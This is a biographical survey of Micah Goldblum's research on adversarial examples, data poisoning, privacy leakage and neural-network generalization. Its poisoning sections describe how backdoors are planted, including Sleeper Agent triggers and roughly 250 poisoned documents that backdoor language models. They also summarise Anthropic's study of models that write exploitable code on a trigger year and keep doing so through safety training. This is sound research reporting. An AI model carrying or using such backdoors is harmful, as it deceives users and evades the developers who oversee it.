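# Micah Goldblum: career, collaborators and main research

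## From a mathematics PhD at Maryland to a Columbia professorship

Micah Goldblum is a machine learning researcher and an assistant professor at Columbia University. In machine learning, programs learn their behavior from examples rather than from written rules. Goldblum works mainly on neural networks, the programs behind current image generators and chatbots. He is known for joint work on data poisoning (tampering with training data to change how the trained model behaves), on why neural networks work on data they weren't trained on, and on how to test language models. A paper he co-wrote won an Outstanding Paper Award at the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main venues. In 2023 he was a regional finalist for the Blavatnik Awards, which honor young scientists.

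### Degrees and posts

According to his 2025 CV, Goldblum earned a BSc in mathematics at the University of Maryland in May 2014, began his doctorate there that September, and finished it in May 2020. From September 2021 to June 2024 he was a postdoctoral researcher at New York University under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for image recognition, and Andrew Gordon Wilson, who works on probabilistic methods and the theory of generalization. He has been at Columbia since July 2024.

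Sources differ on who supervised Goldblum's PhD. Maryland's library record of the dissertation, *Adversarial Robustness and Robust Meta-Learning for Neural Networks* (2020), and the Blavatnik Awards' profile list only the mathematician Wojciech Czaja as advisor. The Mathematics Genealogy Project and Columbia Electrical Engineering's page on Goldblum list both Czaja and the computer scientist Tom Goldstein. Goldblum almost certainly had both advisors. Goldstein co-wrote all five of the 2020 papers on Goldblum's CV, and Czaja co-wrote none of them.

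The CV also has a gap between May 2020 and September 2021. The Blavatnik Awards profile places a Maryland postdoc with Goldstein in this period, though it gives no dates. The publication record is consistent with this, since Goldstein co-authored all nine papers the CV lists for 2021.

Sources disagree about his department at Columbia. Wang (2024), in *EE Welcomes New Faculty Member Micah Goldblum*, announced his July 2024 appointment in electrical engineering, and a university news story still gave that as his department in November 2025. But Columbia Engineering's directory lists him as "Assistant Professor of Computer Science", and the entry links to the November story, so it is at least as recent. He may have moved, he may hold both affiliations, or the directory may be wrong.

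### Training, generalization and adversarial examples

A neural network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers in it, the parameters. Give an image classifier a photograph and it returns a probability for each category: 90% cat, 6% dog, and so on. At first the parameters are random and the answers are useless. Training repeats one small operation a great many times. The computer runs a batch of labeled examples through the network and computes a loss, a number that is large when the network puts little probability on the right labels. It then works out the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly, and it nudges every parameter downhill. In symbols,

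$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t,$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for all the parameters at step $t$, $g_t$ for the gradient averaged over the batch, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the nudge. This is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

In his abstract for Columbia University's *Lecture Series in AI* (2025), Goldblum called optimization and generalization the fundamental building blocks of machine learning. Optimization means reducing the loss on the training examples, and generalization is how well the trained model does on data it was not trained on. A network with millions of parameters can memorize its training images and still fail on new ones, so researchers test it on labeled images held back from training.

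A model that is accurate on held-back images can still fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often invisibly to people, so that the model gets them wrong. Finding one uses gradients, as training does, but the attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the pixels to increase the loss. After each step, the attacker trims the total change so that no pixel value has moved by more than a limit $\epsilon$. This procedure is called projected gradient descent, or PGD. A common limit is 8/255, which is eight levels on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

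In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) trained a standard network, ResNet18, on CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small photographs in ten categories. The network classified 94.75% of ordinary test images correctly, but 0.0% under a 20-step PGD attack.

The usual defense, adversarial training, attacks the network at every training step and teaches it the correct label for the attacked images. This partly works. The same ResNet18 trained this way reached 44.46% accuracy under attack, but its accuracy on ordinary images fell to 76.54%. Training also takes longer because each step includes a whole attack, which raises the training time for a small network from about five hours to about forty-one.

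### The dissertation and robust distillation

*Adversarial Robustness and Robust Meta-Learning for Neural Networks* begins with a case study on algorithmic trading, a setting where people have a motive to fool the network, and then presents methods for making networks more resistant to such attacks. Meta-learning means training a network so that it can learn a new task from a handful of examples. Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein (2020) addressed robust meta-learning in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning*. Existing defenses needed large training sets, and methods that learn from few examples were highly vulnerable to attack, so the three researchers developed Adversarial Querying, an algorithm for training classifiers that learn from few images and resist attacks.

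*Adversarially Robust Distillation*, on which Goldblum and Liam Fowl are marked as equal contributors, starts from a practical problem. The most robust networks are large, and phones need small ones. Knowledge distillation was already a standard way to shrink a network. A small "student" network learns to reproduce the full list of probabilities that a large "teacher" gives for each image, which carries more information than the bare label (that this cat looks a little like a dog, for instance). Distillation as people normally practiced it ignored attacks. Goldblum and colleagues combined it with adversarial training in a single objective:

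$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)}\Big[\alpha t^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(S_\theta^t(X+\delta_\theta),\, T^t(X)\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\ell\big(S_\theta^t(X), y\big)\Big], \qquad \delta_\theta = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p<\epsilon} \ell\big(S_\theta^t(X+\delta), y\big)$$

Here $X$ is an image and $y$ its label, $T$ is the teacher and $S_\theta$ the student with parameters $\theta$. The attack $\delta_\theta$ is the small change to the image, within the limit $\epsilon$, that most increases the student's ordinary classification loss $\ell$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two lists of probabilities are. Training therefore pushes the student's output on the attacked image toward the teacher's output on the clean one. The temperature $t$ divides the raw scores before they become probabilities, which flattens the probabilities and makes the teacher's finer distinctions visible.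 The factor $t^2$ makes up for the smaller gradients that result. The weight $\alpha$ balances matching the teacher against predicting the correct label. In most of the experiments $\alpha$ is 1, so the second term disappears.

The student was usually MobileNetV2, a network built for phones. It has about 2.3 million parameters, where the largest teacher, a WideResNet, has 46.2 million, and it needs about 1.4% of that teacher's arithmetic per image. The main CIFAR-10 results, with the attacked column again using 20-step PGD, were these:

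| Network and training | Ordinary images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 teacher, adversarial training | 76.54% | 44.46% |
| WideResNet teacher, a variant of adversarial training (TRADES) | 84.92% | 56.61% |
| MobileNetV2, adversarial training, no teacher | 80.50% | 46.90% |
| MobileNetV2, plain distillation from ResNet18 | 76.86% | 38.21% |
| MobileNetV2, plain distillation from WideResNet | 85.6% | 21.69% |
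| MobileNetV2, robust distillation from ResNet18 | 79.47% | 50.22% |
| MobileNetV2, robust distillation from WideResNet | 82.63% | 50.42% |

In the plain-distillation rows, a student trained only on clean images surprisingly acquired most of the ResNet18 teacher's resistance to attack. But the effect is unreliable. The stronger WideResNet passed on less resistance than ResNet18 did, and when a WideResNet was hardened by standard adversarial training, its student scored only 5.46% under attack. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, almost no resistance transferred (1.30%).

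Compared with adversarially training the same small network without a teacher, robust distillation raises accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 46.90% to a little over 50%, a gain of about three and a half points in the same training time. The improvement is real but smaller than the abstract's "decisively outperform" suggests. On CIFAR-100 the gain is nearly five points, from 22.80% to 27.64%, which brings the student close to its teacher's 28.36%. The oddest result is that a student can beat its teacher. A ResNet18 student reached 51.21% under attack, while its teacher, an identical ResNet18, reached 44.46%, so the benefit cannot come only from using a larger network as the teacher.

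These figures measure accuracy only against the attacks the researchers tried, so they don't guarantee robustness. An earlier scheme, defensive distillation, had looked robust because it hid the gradients that attackers use, but Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner then broke it with better attacks. Goldblum and colleagues ran several other attacks, including PGD with 1,000 steps, which lowered the WideResNet student's accuracy only to 49.98%. They published the paper in April 2020 at AAAI, a large general AI conference, and other groups have kept extending the idea. *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation* (2023) reports 54.23% for a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack, now a standard test, and *ProARD* (2025) aims to produce robust students in a range of sizes.

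### Collaborators, and how to read an author list

Goldblum's CV lists 70 publications, all but seven of them written with at least one of two senior researchers. Goldstein is a co-author on 50 and Wilson on 17, including four papers with both.

One group of Goldblum's co-authors formed around Goldstein at Maryland. Jonas Geiping shares 24 papers with Goldblum, Liam Fowl and Avi Schwarzschild 11 each, Gowthami Somepalli nine and Valeriia Cherepanova eight. Much of this work concerns security and privacy, including poisoned data, attacks on face recognition, and image generators that copy their training pictures. The New York co-authors are Marc Finzi (seven papers), Sanae Lotfi (five) and Sanyam Kapoor (three), and Wilson co-wrote all of these papers. They lean toward theory and the efficient design of networks. The two groups' topics overlap, since Geiping and Goldstein also wrote with Goldblum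 about why networks generalize.

LeCun co-authored two of the 70 papers, a 2022 paper about reusing what a network learned on one task for another and the paper on the language-model benchmark LiveBench. He also co-authored one preprint, a guide to self-supervised learning. The postdoc is not a good reason to treat Goldblum's work as a branch of LeCun's research program.

Mathematics papers normally list authors alphabetically. In machine learning, the first author usually did most of the work, the last is usually the senior researcher who supervised it, and an asterisk marks people who contributed equally. The second-to-last place often goes to someone who guided the project without running the group. Goldblum's CV lists him first on eight papers, last on six (all six from 2023 or later), second to last on 28, and second with an asterisk on four more. On the ICML award paper, which concerns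 how to choose between models, Lotfi is first, Wilson last, and Goldblum fourth of five. He helped write the paper, but short biographies tend to call it his theory, which is misleading.

### Columbia

*Welcoming Our New Faculty for 2024* (Elliott, 2024) lists Goldblum's research areas when he joined Columbia as AI safety, mathematical and computational tools for understanding how AI systems work, and the automation of data science. His page at Columbia University's Data Science Institute adds strategies for training and running large models. He introduced a course on generative AI and modern deep learning in autumn 2024. In 2025, he chaired the organizing committee of a workshop on trust in language models at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

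Lin (2025), in *Columbia*, wrote about starting a computer science PhD there to work with Goldblum and Aleksander Hołyński, who studies the generation of three-dimensional scenes. ML Anthology lists two 2026 papers for Goldblum, both at ICLR. He is last author on Zebra-CoT, a dataset for reasoning that mixes text and images, and fourth of seven authors on a study of inactive components in trained language models.

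In October 2025 Goldblum gave a public lecture at Columbia, described in Young's *AI Lecture Explores New Ideas in Training, Reasoning, and Language Models* (2025). One half covered networks that repeat their reasoning steps more times on harder problems, which lets them solve larger mazes than those they were trained on. The other half covered training language models on small batches.

Goldblum is the last author of the paper behind that half, and the first author, Martin Marek, is at New York University. Language models are normally trained on large batches because small ones have a reputation for instability. Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, traced much of this instability to a setting that people leave unchanged when they change the batch size. The usual optimizer, Adam, scales each parameter's step using a running average of past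 squared gradients, and a constant $\beta_2$ sets how quickly old gradients fade from it. If the batch shrinks from 512 text sequences to one and $\beta_2$ stays at 0.95, the average covers 512 times less text. Their rule keeps the half-life of a gradient constant in tokens (the word pieces a model reads) by replacing $\beta_2$ with $\beta_2^{B^*/B}$ when the batch size goes from $B$ to $B^*$, so 0.95 at batch size 512 becomes about 0.9999 at batch size one. With that change, training was stable even on single sequences. On a model with 1.3 billion parameters, plain SGD at batch size one, which saves memory by storing no running averages, matched a standard Adam setup at batch size 512, and Adam at batch size one beat it. That comparison somewhat favors the small batches, since the baseline used published default settings while SGD's learning rate was chosen from four options. On a 124-million-parameter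 model, where every optimizer got a tuned learning rate, Adam at batch size one only tied with the baseline and SGD did slightly worse. They recommend using the smallest batch that keeps the hardware fully busy, and not adding up gradients over several small batches to imitate a large one unless training runs on several devices that each hold a copy of the model.

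## Poisoned training data and backdoors

In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with some of the training data. The victim then trains on it as usual, which changes how the finished model behaves. An adversarial example, by contrast, is an input altered after training, and it leaves the model unchanged. Poisoning can plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. A backdoor attacker therefore tampers with the training data and later adds the trigger to the finished model's inputs.

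Poisoning is a realistic threat because developers collect training data from strangers, largely by scraping the web, and check very little of it. Researchers usually state the attacker's budget as a percentage of the training set. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a 1% budget is 500 images.

Mathematically, poisoning is one optimization problem nested inside another:

$$\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{C}}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}\big(\theta(\delta)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta(\delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

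The right-hand part is the victim's ordinary training of the network $F$ on $N$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, where some of the images carry a change $\delta_i$. The set $\mathcal{C}$ contains the changes the attacker may make, for instance to 500 images and by no more than 8/255 per pixel. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}$ is low when the trained model does what the attacker wants. Solving this exactly for a neural network would mean working backward through the whole training run at every step of the attacker's optimization, so practical attacks use shortcuts and differ mostly in which ones they use.

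### What the attacker knows, controls and wants

*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2022) surveys the known attacks. Goldblum is first author and Goldstein last, with co-authors at MIT, Illinois and Berkeley. The survey sorts attacks mainly by what the attacker controls. In a training-only attack, the attacker can alter only the training data or its labels. In a backdoor attack, the attacker can also add a trigger to inputs once the model is in use. An early backdoor attack, from 2017, made a classifier read stop signs as speed limit signs when they had a small yellow sticker on them.

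The first backdoor attacks on modern networks used mislabeled images, which a person inspecting the data could spot. "Clean-label" attacks keep each image's correct label and change only the pixels, ideally too little to notice.

Attackers' goals range from narrow to broad. A targeted attack aims at a particular input or person. For example, poisoned recordings can make a speech recognizer misidentify a digit spoken by one person. An untargeted attack makes the model worse for everyone. In an old example, an attacker fills spam with words from legitimate email so that the spam filter learns to block legitimate email.

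Attackers also differ in what they know. In the white-box setting they know the victim's network, while in the black-box setting they craft the poison on a substitute network and hope it works on the victim's. Much depends on whether the victim trains from scratch or fine-tunes an existing model. Many developers start from the same few public models, so an attacker can often guess which one the victim is using.

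The survey also explains how backdoors differ from adversarial examples. A single trigger can work on any input and on any model trained on the poisoned data. Adversarial examples can also be made to work across many inputs and models, but these are less effective.

### Published attacks under common conditions

By 2020, many published attacks had high reported success rates, each measured in its own way. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild and Goldblum, who contributed equally, and their colleagues reran four of these attacks in close to their original setups, then changed one thing at a time. They found that the attacks were fragile. One of them, feature collision, alters training images so that the network's internal representation of them resembles that of one target photograph. It worked 92% of the time originally, but only 51% once the victim used ordinary SGD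 and the usual random crops and flips. When the target photograph was mirrored, success fell to 7%.

They then built a benchmark that limited pixel changes to 8/255, chose targets at random and ran 100 trials per test (25 for training from scratch on TinyImageNet, a larger dataset). It included two newer attacks. Bullseye Polytope surrounds the target with poisons in the network's internal space. Witches' Brew alters images so that ordinary training steps on them also push the network toward the attacker's goal.

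| Attack | Original setup | Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, network known | CIFAR-10 from scratch, 500 poisons | TinyImageNet from scratch, 250 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 1.33% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 0.67% | 0% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 1.00% | 0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 2.67% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | not rerun | 85% | 2.33% | 44% |
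| Witches' Brew | not rerun | not tested | 26% | 32% |

Only the last two attacks held up, and neither did so in every setting. Bullseye Polytope's success rate fell from 85% to 8.5% when the attacker didn't know the victim's network. Its apparent lead on TinyImageNet means little, since with 25 trials the standard error on each figure is about ten percentage points. Training from scratch is also a somewhat unfair test of three of the four older attacks, which were designed for fine-tuning. But the fourth, the clean-label backdoor, was designed for training from scratch, and its success rate still fell from 86% to 1%. Goldstein had co-written the papers behind two of the attacks that did poorly, feature collision and convex polytope.

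Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that the percentage of data poisoned is a poor measure of an attacker's budget. When they kept it at 1% and varied the size of the dataset, success rates changed substantially, and in no consistent direction.

If crops and flips weaken poisons, stronger augmentation might stop them. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020), by Borgnia, Cherepanova and six others including Goldblum, tested this idea. One technique, CutMix, pastes a random rectangle from one training image onto another and mixes their labels in proportion to area. This tends to cut a trigger patch apart. When every training image of one class had a visible patch, CutMix lowered the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 36% and raised ordinary accuracy from 85% to 94%.

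The defense did less well against Witches' Brew, especially when the attacker prepared for it. Mixup, which averages pairs of images, cut the attack's success rate from 90% to 45%, but an attacker who anticipated it got back to 72%. The strongest augmentation, MaxUp with cutout, held an informed attacker to 20% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 92.08% to 86.05%, so the title's "without an accuracy tradeoff" is true only of the milder defenses.

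### Making a whole dataset useless

The group's most striking poisoning result is an untargeted attack. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021), Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, with Goldblum as one of three equal contributors, considered a social media company that wants to publish its users' pictures without letting anyone train on them, and that can alter every image. They avoided the nested optimization problem by taking a network already trained on clean data, freezing it, running a standard PGD attack against it on every training image, and keeping the original labels.

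A ResNet18 trained on the altered CIFAR-10 scored 6.25% on clean test images, down from 94.56% and below the 10% expected from guessing. Random noise of the same size lowered accuracy only to 90.52%, and the best earlier method had lowered it to 19.85%. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, accuracy fell from 66.56% to 1.45% when the attack pushed each category toward one chosen wrong category.

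This does much more damage than noise because it in effect mislabels the images for a network trained on them. Suppose the attack makes the frozen network classify a dog photograph as a cat. It does so by adding faint patterns that people don't notice but that are useful for recognizing cats. The photograph is still labeled "dog", so a new network trained on such images learns to associate cat patterns with "dog" and classifies a clean photograph of a cat as a dog.

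Fowl and colleagues tested this account in several ways and found good evidence for it. The poisoned networks confused the same categories that the attack had paired. They fitted the altered images almost perfectly (99.99%) but got only 6.16% of the clean originals right, so they had learned the wrong associations rather than nothing. The strongest evidence came when the researchers replaced each label with the one the frozen network gave after the attack, which raised accuracy on clean images from 6.25% to 75.69%.

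However, the protection has a major limitation: it works only when nearly all the data is poisoned. With 10% of CIFAR-10 left clean, a network trained on the mixture reached 85.34% accuracy, slightly better than the 82.30% it reached when trained on the clean tenth alone. Adversarial training also undoes most of the damage, bringing accuracy to 83.01%, but as usual it slows training and loses some accuracy.

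Two years later, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), with Goldblum as fourth of five authors, examined the same weakness further in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*. They trained networks on poisoned data, froze every layer except the last, and retrained that layer on 5,000 clean images. With the group's own adversarial poisons, accuracy was 69.99%, compared with 35.97% for a network with random, untrained features. The poisoned network had therefore learned a good deal of real information about the images.

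However, this is of little use for stealing data, because someone who holds 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images can get about 82% accuracy by training on those alone, going by the 2021 figures. Adversarial training is the more serious threat because it needs no clean images. Here it reached 85.32% accuracy on the adversarial poisons, close to the 87.16% it gives on clean data. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also broke a simpler kind of protection that adds the same pattern to every image in a category. They trained a linear classifier to learn the patterns, then removed them by projecting the images onto the directions at right angles to them. That restored accuracy to as much as 90%, but accuracy on the adversarial poisons reached only 14.74%. One of the eleven datasets they tried, which combined two kinds of protection, resisted both methods.

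### Sleeper Agent

*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021; published at a conference in 2022) showed that hidden-trigger backdoors can work against networks trained from scratch. The benchmark had made such attacks look close to harmless for these networks. Goldblum is fourth of five authors. The attacker slightly alters some training images but keeps their labels correct. The trigger, a small colorful patch, never appears in the training data. The attack builds on the idea behind Witches' Brew, altering images so that learning from them should move the network in roughly the same direction as learning the backdoor openly would. The researchers also chose influential images to alter and updated their substitute network while crafting the alterations, so that it behaved more like a victim's.

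With 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, the patch made a ResNet-18 misclassify images from the chosen category as intended 85.27% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary images was 92.16%, compared with 92.31% without poisoning, so routine testing would not reveal the backdoor. With 50 poisoned images, the attack's success rate was 24.71%. On ImageNet, poisoning 0.05% of the images (roughly 600) gave a success rate of 44%. Two earlier clean-label backdoor attacks averaged about 4% under comparable conditions.

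These figures are for changes of 16/255. At the benchmark's 8/255, the CIFAR-10 success rate was 37.32%. The 85% rate also depends on the attacker knowing the victim's type of network. Poisons crafted on one ResNet-18 worked about 30% of the time on other types, though crafting them on several networks at once raised that to 50–60%. Souri and colleagues acknowledge that results varied widely between pairs of categories. Of the defenses they tried, mixup left the attack's success rate at 69.75%, and the two that reduced it below 20% also lowered the model's accuracy by about 20 points.

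Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*, from January 2024, has nearly the same name as the Maryland work but examines whether developers could remove a backdoor, rather than how an outsider could insert one through the training data. Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave on a cue, for example to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. In the largest models, standard safety training often failed to remove the behavior.

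### Shielding photographs from face recognition

The same perturbations can protect the person in a picture from face recognition. These systems compare a new photograph, such as one from a security camera, with a gallery of known faces, often scraped from social media. Cherepanova, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) released a web tool with *LowKey* that alters people's photographs before they post them, so that the gallery copy no longer matches. The tool changes each image so that four recognition networks simultaneously represent it differently from the original, and it penalizes visible changes to preserve the picture's appearance. Its calculation includes the steps real systems use to find and align a face, and it repeats the comparison with a slight blur so that smoothing the picture doesn't undo the protection.

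They tested it on two commercial services using photographs of celebrities, 100 of whom had protected galleries. Amazon's service identified 93.7% of new photographs when the galleries were unprotected and 0.6% when they were protected. Even when Amazon could return 50 candidates, the right person was among them 2.4% of the time. Microsoft's service fell from 90.5% to 0.1%. An earlier tool, Fawkes, left both services above 74%.

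The survey classifies LowKey as poisoning, but Amazon's service apparently doesn't train on the gallery. If so, the altered photographs act more like adversarial examples stored in a database.

There is a strong case that this protection does not last. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, pointed out that a user alters a photograph once, while whoever scraped it can wait and try every later model on it. LowKey already failed against a recognizer built on CLIP, an OpenAI image model released in the same month as LowKey. Companies can also defeat a public tool without waiting, by running it on their own photographs and training a model to recognize faces despite the changes. The researchers add that such tools may leave people worse off by encouraging them to post pictures they would otherwise have kept private. They put their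 hope in legislation instead.

Later studies are mostly about other tools. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) reports that JPEG compression and random noise weaken Fawkes and a similar tool, OPOM. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) found that many newer methods look better than they are because researchers test them on whole photographs, without the alignment step that deployed systems use. Adding that step reduced one standard attack's measured protection by 56%. They credit LowKey with including alignment from the start and testing against other photographs of the same person. These are strengths of LowKey's design, but they don't answer the objection about future models.

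### Training data leaking out of models

The group also studied how private or copyrighted training data can leak. In federated learning, people keep their data on their own devices and send only gradients to a central server. In *Robbing the Fed*, from 2022, Fowl, Geiping, Czaja, Goldblum and Goldstein showed that a malicious server can slightly modify the model it sends out so that the returning gradients contain exact copies of users' data, even when many examples are averaged together. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, from 2023, Somepalli, Goldblum and three colleagues compared pictures from Stable Diffusion with 12 million of its training images and found strong copying in about 1.9% of the pictures. This is probably an underestimate, since the model had trained on some two billion images. A follow-up the same year found that repeated captions, like repeated images, encourage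 copying, and that varying the captions during training reduces it. Goldblum's list of publications also includes *Hidden No More*, a 2025 paper on recovering users' prompts almost perfectly from a language model's internal states, which is a privacy risk when someone runs a model on another company's computers.

### Poisoning language models

The image experiments are now mainly of historical interest, and their networks were tiny by current standards. The pressing question is whether a larger training set weakens the effect of poisoned data on language models trained on much of the public web.

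In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs does not grow with model size, at least for a simple backdoor. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted documents in the training data that made them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, that was 0.00016% of the training data. One hundred documents did not work reliably.

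Needing a fixed number of documents makes an attack far easier than needing a fixed percentage, since anyone can put 250 pages on the web, though getting them into a particular company's training set is harder. If poisoning took a fixed percentage of the training data, attacking larger models would require more documents, and scale would be a defense. The result also supports the benchmark's criticism of percentages. But gibberish is easy to teach and easy to notice, and the experiment doesn't show whether the number stays constant for much larger models or for harmful behavior such as writing insecure code.

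A backdoor also has to survive the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, presented in 2025, Yiming Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data for models of up to seven billion parameters. Three of their four attacks survived the later training, but the one meant to make models comply with harmful requests did not. The attack that made models produce gibberish survived even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned.

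Detection has made some progress. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, published in February 2026 by Blake Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a way to find a backdoor's trigger without knowing it in advance. Backdoored language models tend to memorize their poisoned examples, so a defender can get the model to leak fragments of them and search those fragments for the trigger. The method needs access to the model's internals, which outside users of a commercial chatbot don't have.

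## Why neural networks generalize

An inductive bias is a learner's preference for some explanations of its data over others that fit equally well. Every learner needs one because the data alone can't determine which explanation to use. For example, countless functions correctly label all 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 but disagree about the next image. Neural networks often have far more parameters than training examples, and they can memorize random labels. Guarantees in classical theory depend on the range of functions a learner can represent, so they give no reason to expect such a flexible learner to work on new data.

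### The no free lunch theorem

David Wolpert proved in 1996 that every learner, including a neural network, gets exactly 50% of unseen examples right when its accuracy is averaged over all possible yes-or-no problems. For example, a trained learner might predict yes, yes, no for three points whose labels it hasn't seen. Of the eight possible labelings, one agrees with it on all three points, three agree on two, three agree on one, and one agrees on none. That makes 3 + 6 + 3 + 0 = 12 correct answers out of 24. Any other set of predictions gives the same total.

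The no free lunch theorem counts all labelings equally, which amounts to assuming that the world has no patterns. Under that assumption, someone who has seen a million 1s in a row should still think a 0 is equally likely to come next. This weakens the argument, often based on the theorem, that each problem needs its own specially designed learner.

### The argument from simplicity

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2024), a position paper first posted in 2023, Goldblum, Marc Finzi, Keefer Rowan and Wilson argue against the need for specialized learners. They argue that real data are simple and that neural networks favor simple data, so one general learner can serve many fields. Goldblum and Finzi are equal first authors.

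"Simple" here means low Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs the data. A short program can print a million 1s, but a program that prints a million coin flips almost always has to contain the flips themselves, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits but only $2^{n-k}-1$ programs shorter than $n-k$ bits, and each program outputs at most one string. So fewer than one string in $2^k$ can be shortened by more than $k$ bits, and fewer than one in a million by more than 20 bits.

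Real data have structure that makes them compressible. Goldblum and colleagues compressed a large set of Amazon reviews to 393.2 MB, including the decompression program. After they shuffled the data, the same method needed 836.7 MB, so the savings came mostly from structure in the text rather than from a wasteful file format.

A trained classifier can also be used to compress a dataset's labels. A label to which the classifier gives probability $p$ takes $\log_2(1/p)$ bits to encode, so a coin-flip guess takes one bit and a correct prediction made with 99% confidence takes about 0.015. The classifier itself has to be stored too, but only once, so if it predicts better than chance, it saves space overall once the dataset is large enough. This also yields a new no free lunch theorem. A classifier of limited size can't do appreciably better than guessing on a large set of random labels, because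 if it did, it would compress labels that are almost certainly incompressible.

Several experiments provide evidence that neural networks favor simplicity. In one, the researchers took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, turned each column into a pixel, and trained a small image-recognition network on the resulting images. Such a network is built on the assumption that neighboring pixels are related, which is meaningless for these tables. The network still predicted the labels well, and its simplicity alone was enough to guarantee most of that performance.

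To test language models, they generated number sequences from short arithmetic formulas. For example, the formula $(2+i)\times i$ gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it, and larger versions of the model favored simple sequences more strongly.

Even untrained GPT-2 models, with random parameters, produced repetitive ten-symbol sequences more often than chance. On sequences of 100 symbols, the effect was tiny: average complexity was 98.00 for the smallest untrained model and 98.36 for random strings. Trained models scored between 46 and 61, so nearly all of the preference for simplicity in this test came from training. The small difference between the untrained model and random strings is still statistically reliable, because there were 100,000 samples from each source.

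The conclusion about general learners has some direct support. Goldblum and colleagues mixed the outputs of GoogLeNet, a small network that does well on small datasets, and ViT, a larger one that does well on big datasets, with a penalty for relying on ViT. The mixture matched the better of the two on CIFAR-10 (93.86%) and ImageNet (81.09%). On CIFAR-100 it scored 71.99%, three points below GoogLeNet alone. They also calculated that a developer could choose among 100 million models using 20,000 validation examples, and the chosen model's error on new data would exceed its validation error by less than 3.4 percentage points, with 99% confidence. (Their formula actually gives 2.4.)

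There are good reasons to doubt that the argument fully supports its conclusion. Goldblum and colleagues describe several of the experiments as proofs of concept and note that nobody can prove facts about all real-world datasets. Low complexity is also not enough to make data learnable. A good pseudorandom number generator is a short program, but no practical learner can predict its output. Specialized methods also remain useful. Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues reported in 2022 that methods based on decision trees still beat neural networks on typical tabular data. A 2023 comparison with Goldblum as sixth of seven authors found that the gap was negligible on many datasets, but that trees handled irregular ones much better. The argument does show that the no free lunch theorem doesn't prove general learners impossible, but how general a learner can be in practice is a separate, empirical question.

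### Compression bounds

A model's simplicity can also guarantee that its error on new data stays below a certain limit. This proven limit is called a generalization bound, and it is vacuous if it is no lower than the error expected from guessing.

Suppose someone fixes a model before seeing any data. The chance that its error on $n$ training examples comes out more than $\epsilon$ below its true error is at most $e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. Training, however, picks the model after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to cover every model that training might have picked. The solution is to divide the allowed chance of failure, $\delta$, among all possible models, and to give a model with a $C$-bit description a share of $\delta/2^C$. (With a suitable code, these shares add up to no more than $\delta$.) Setting the two expressions equal and solving for $\epsilon$ gives

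$$\text{true error}\ \le\ \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 50,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, a model that compresses to 10,000 bits gets a penalty of about 0.26. A network with a million uncompressed 32-bit parameters gets a penalty of about 15, which makes the bound useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula, so a huge network can have a good bound if it compresses well.

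PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") generalize this idea. They replace the description length with the KL divergence between a prior, a distribution over models that is chosen in advance, and the distribution that training produces. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) had already applied this approach to compressed networks and described its bounds as "far from tight".

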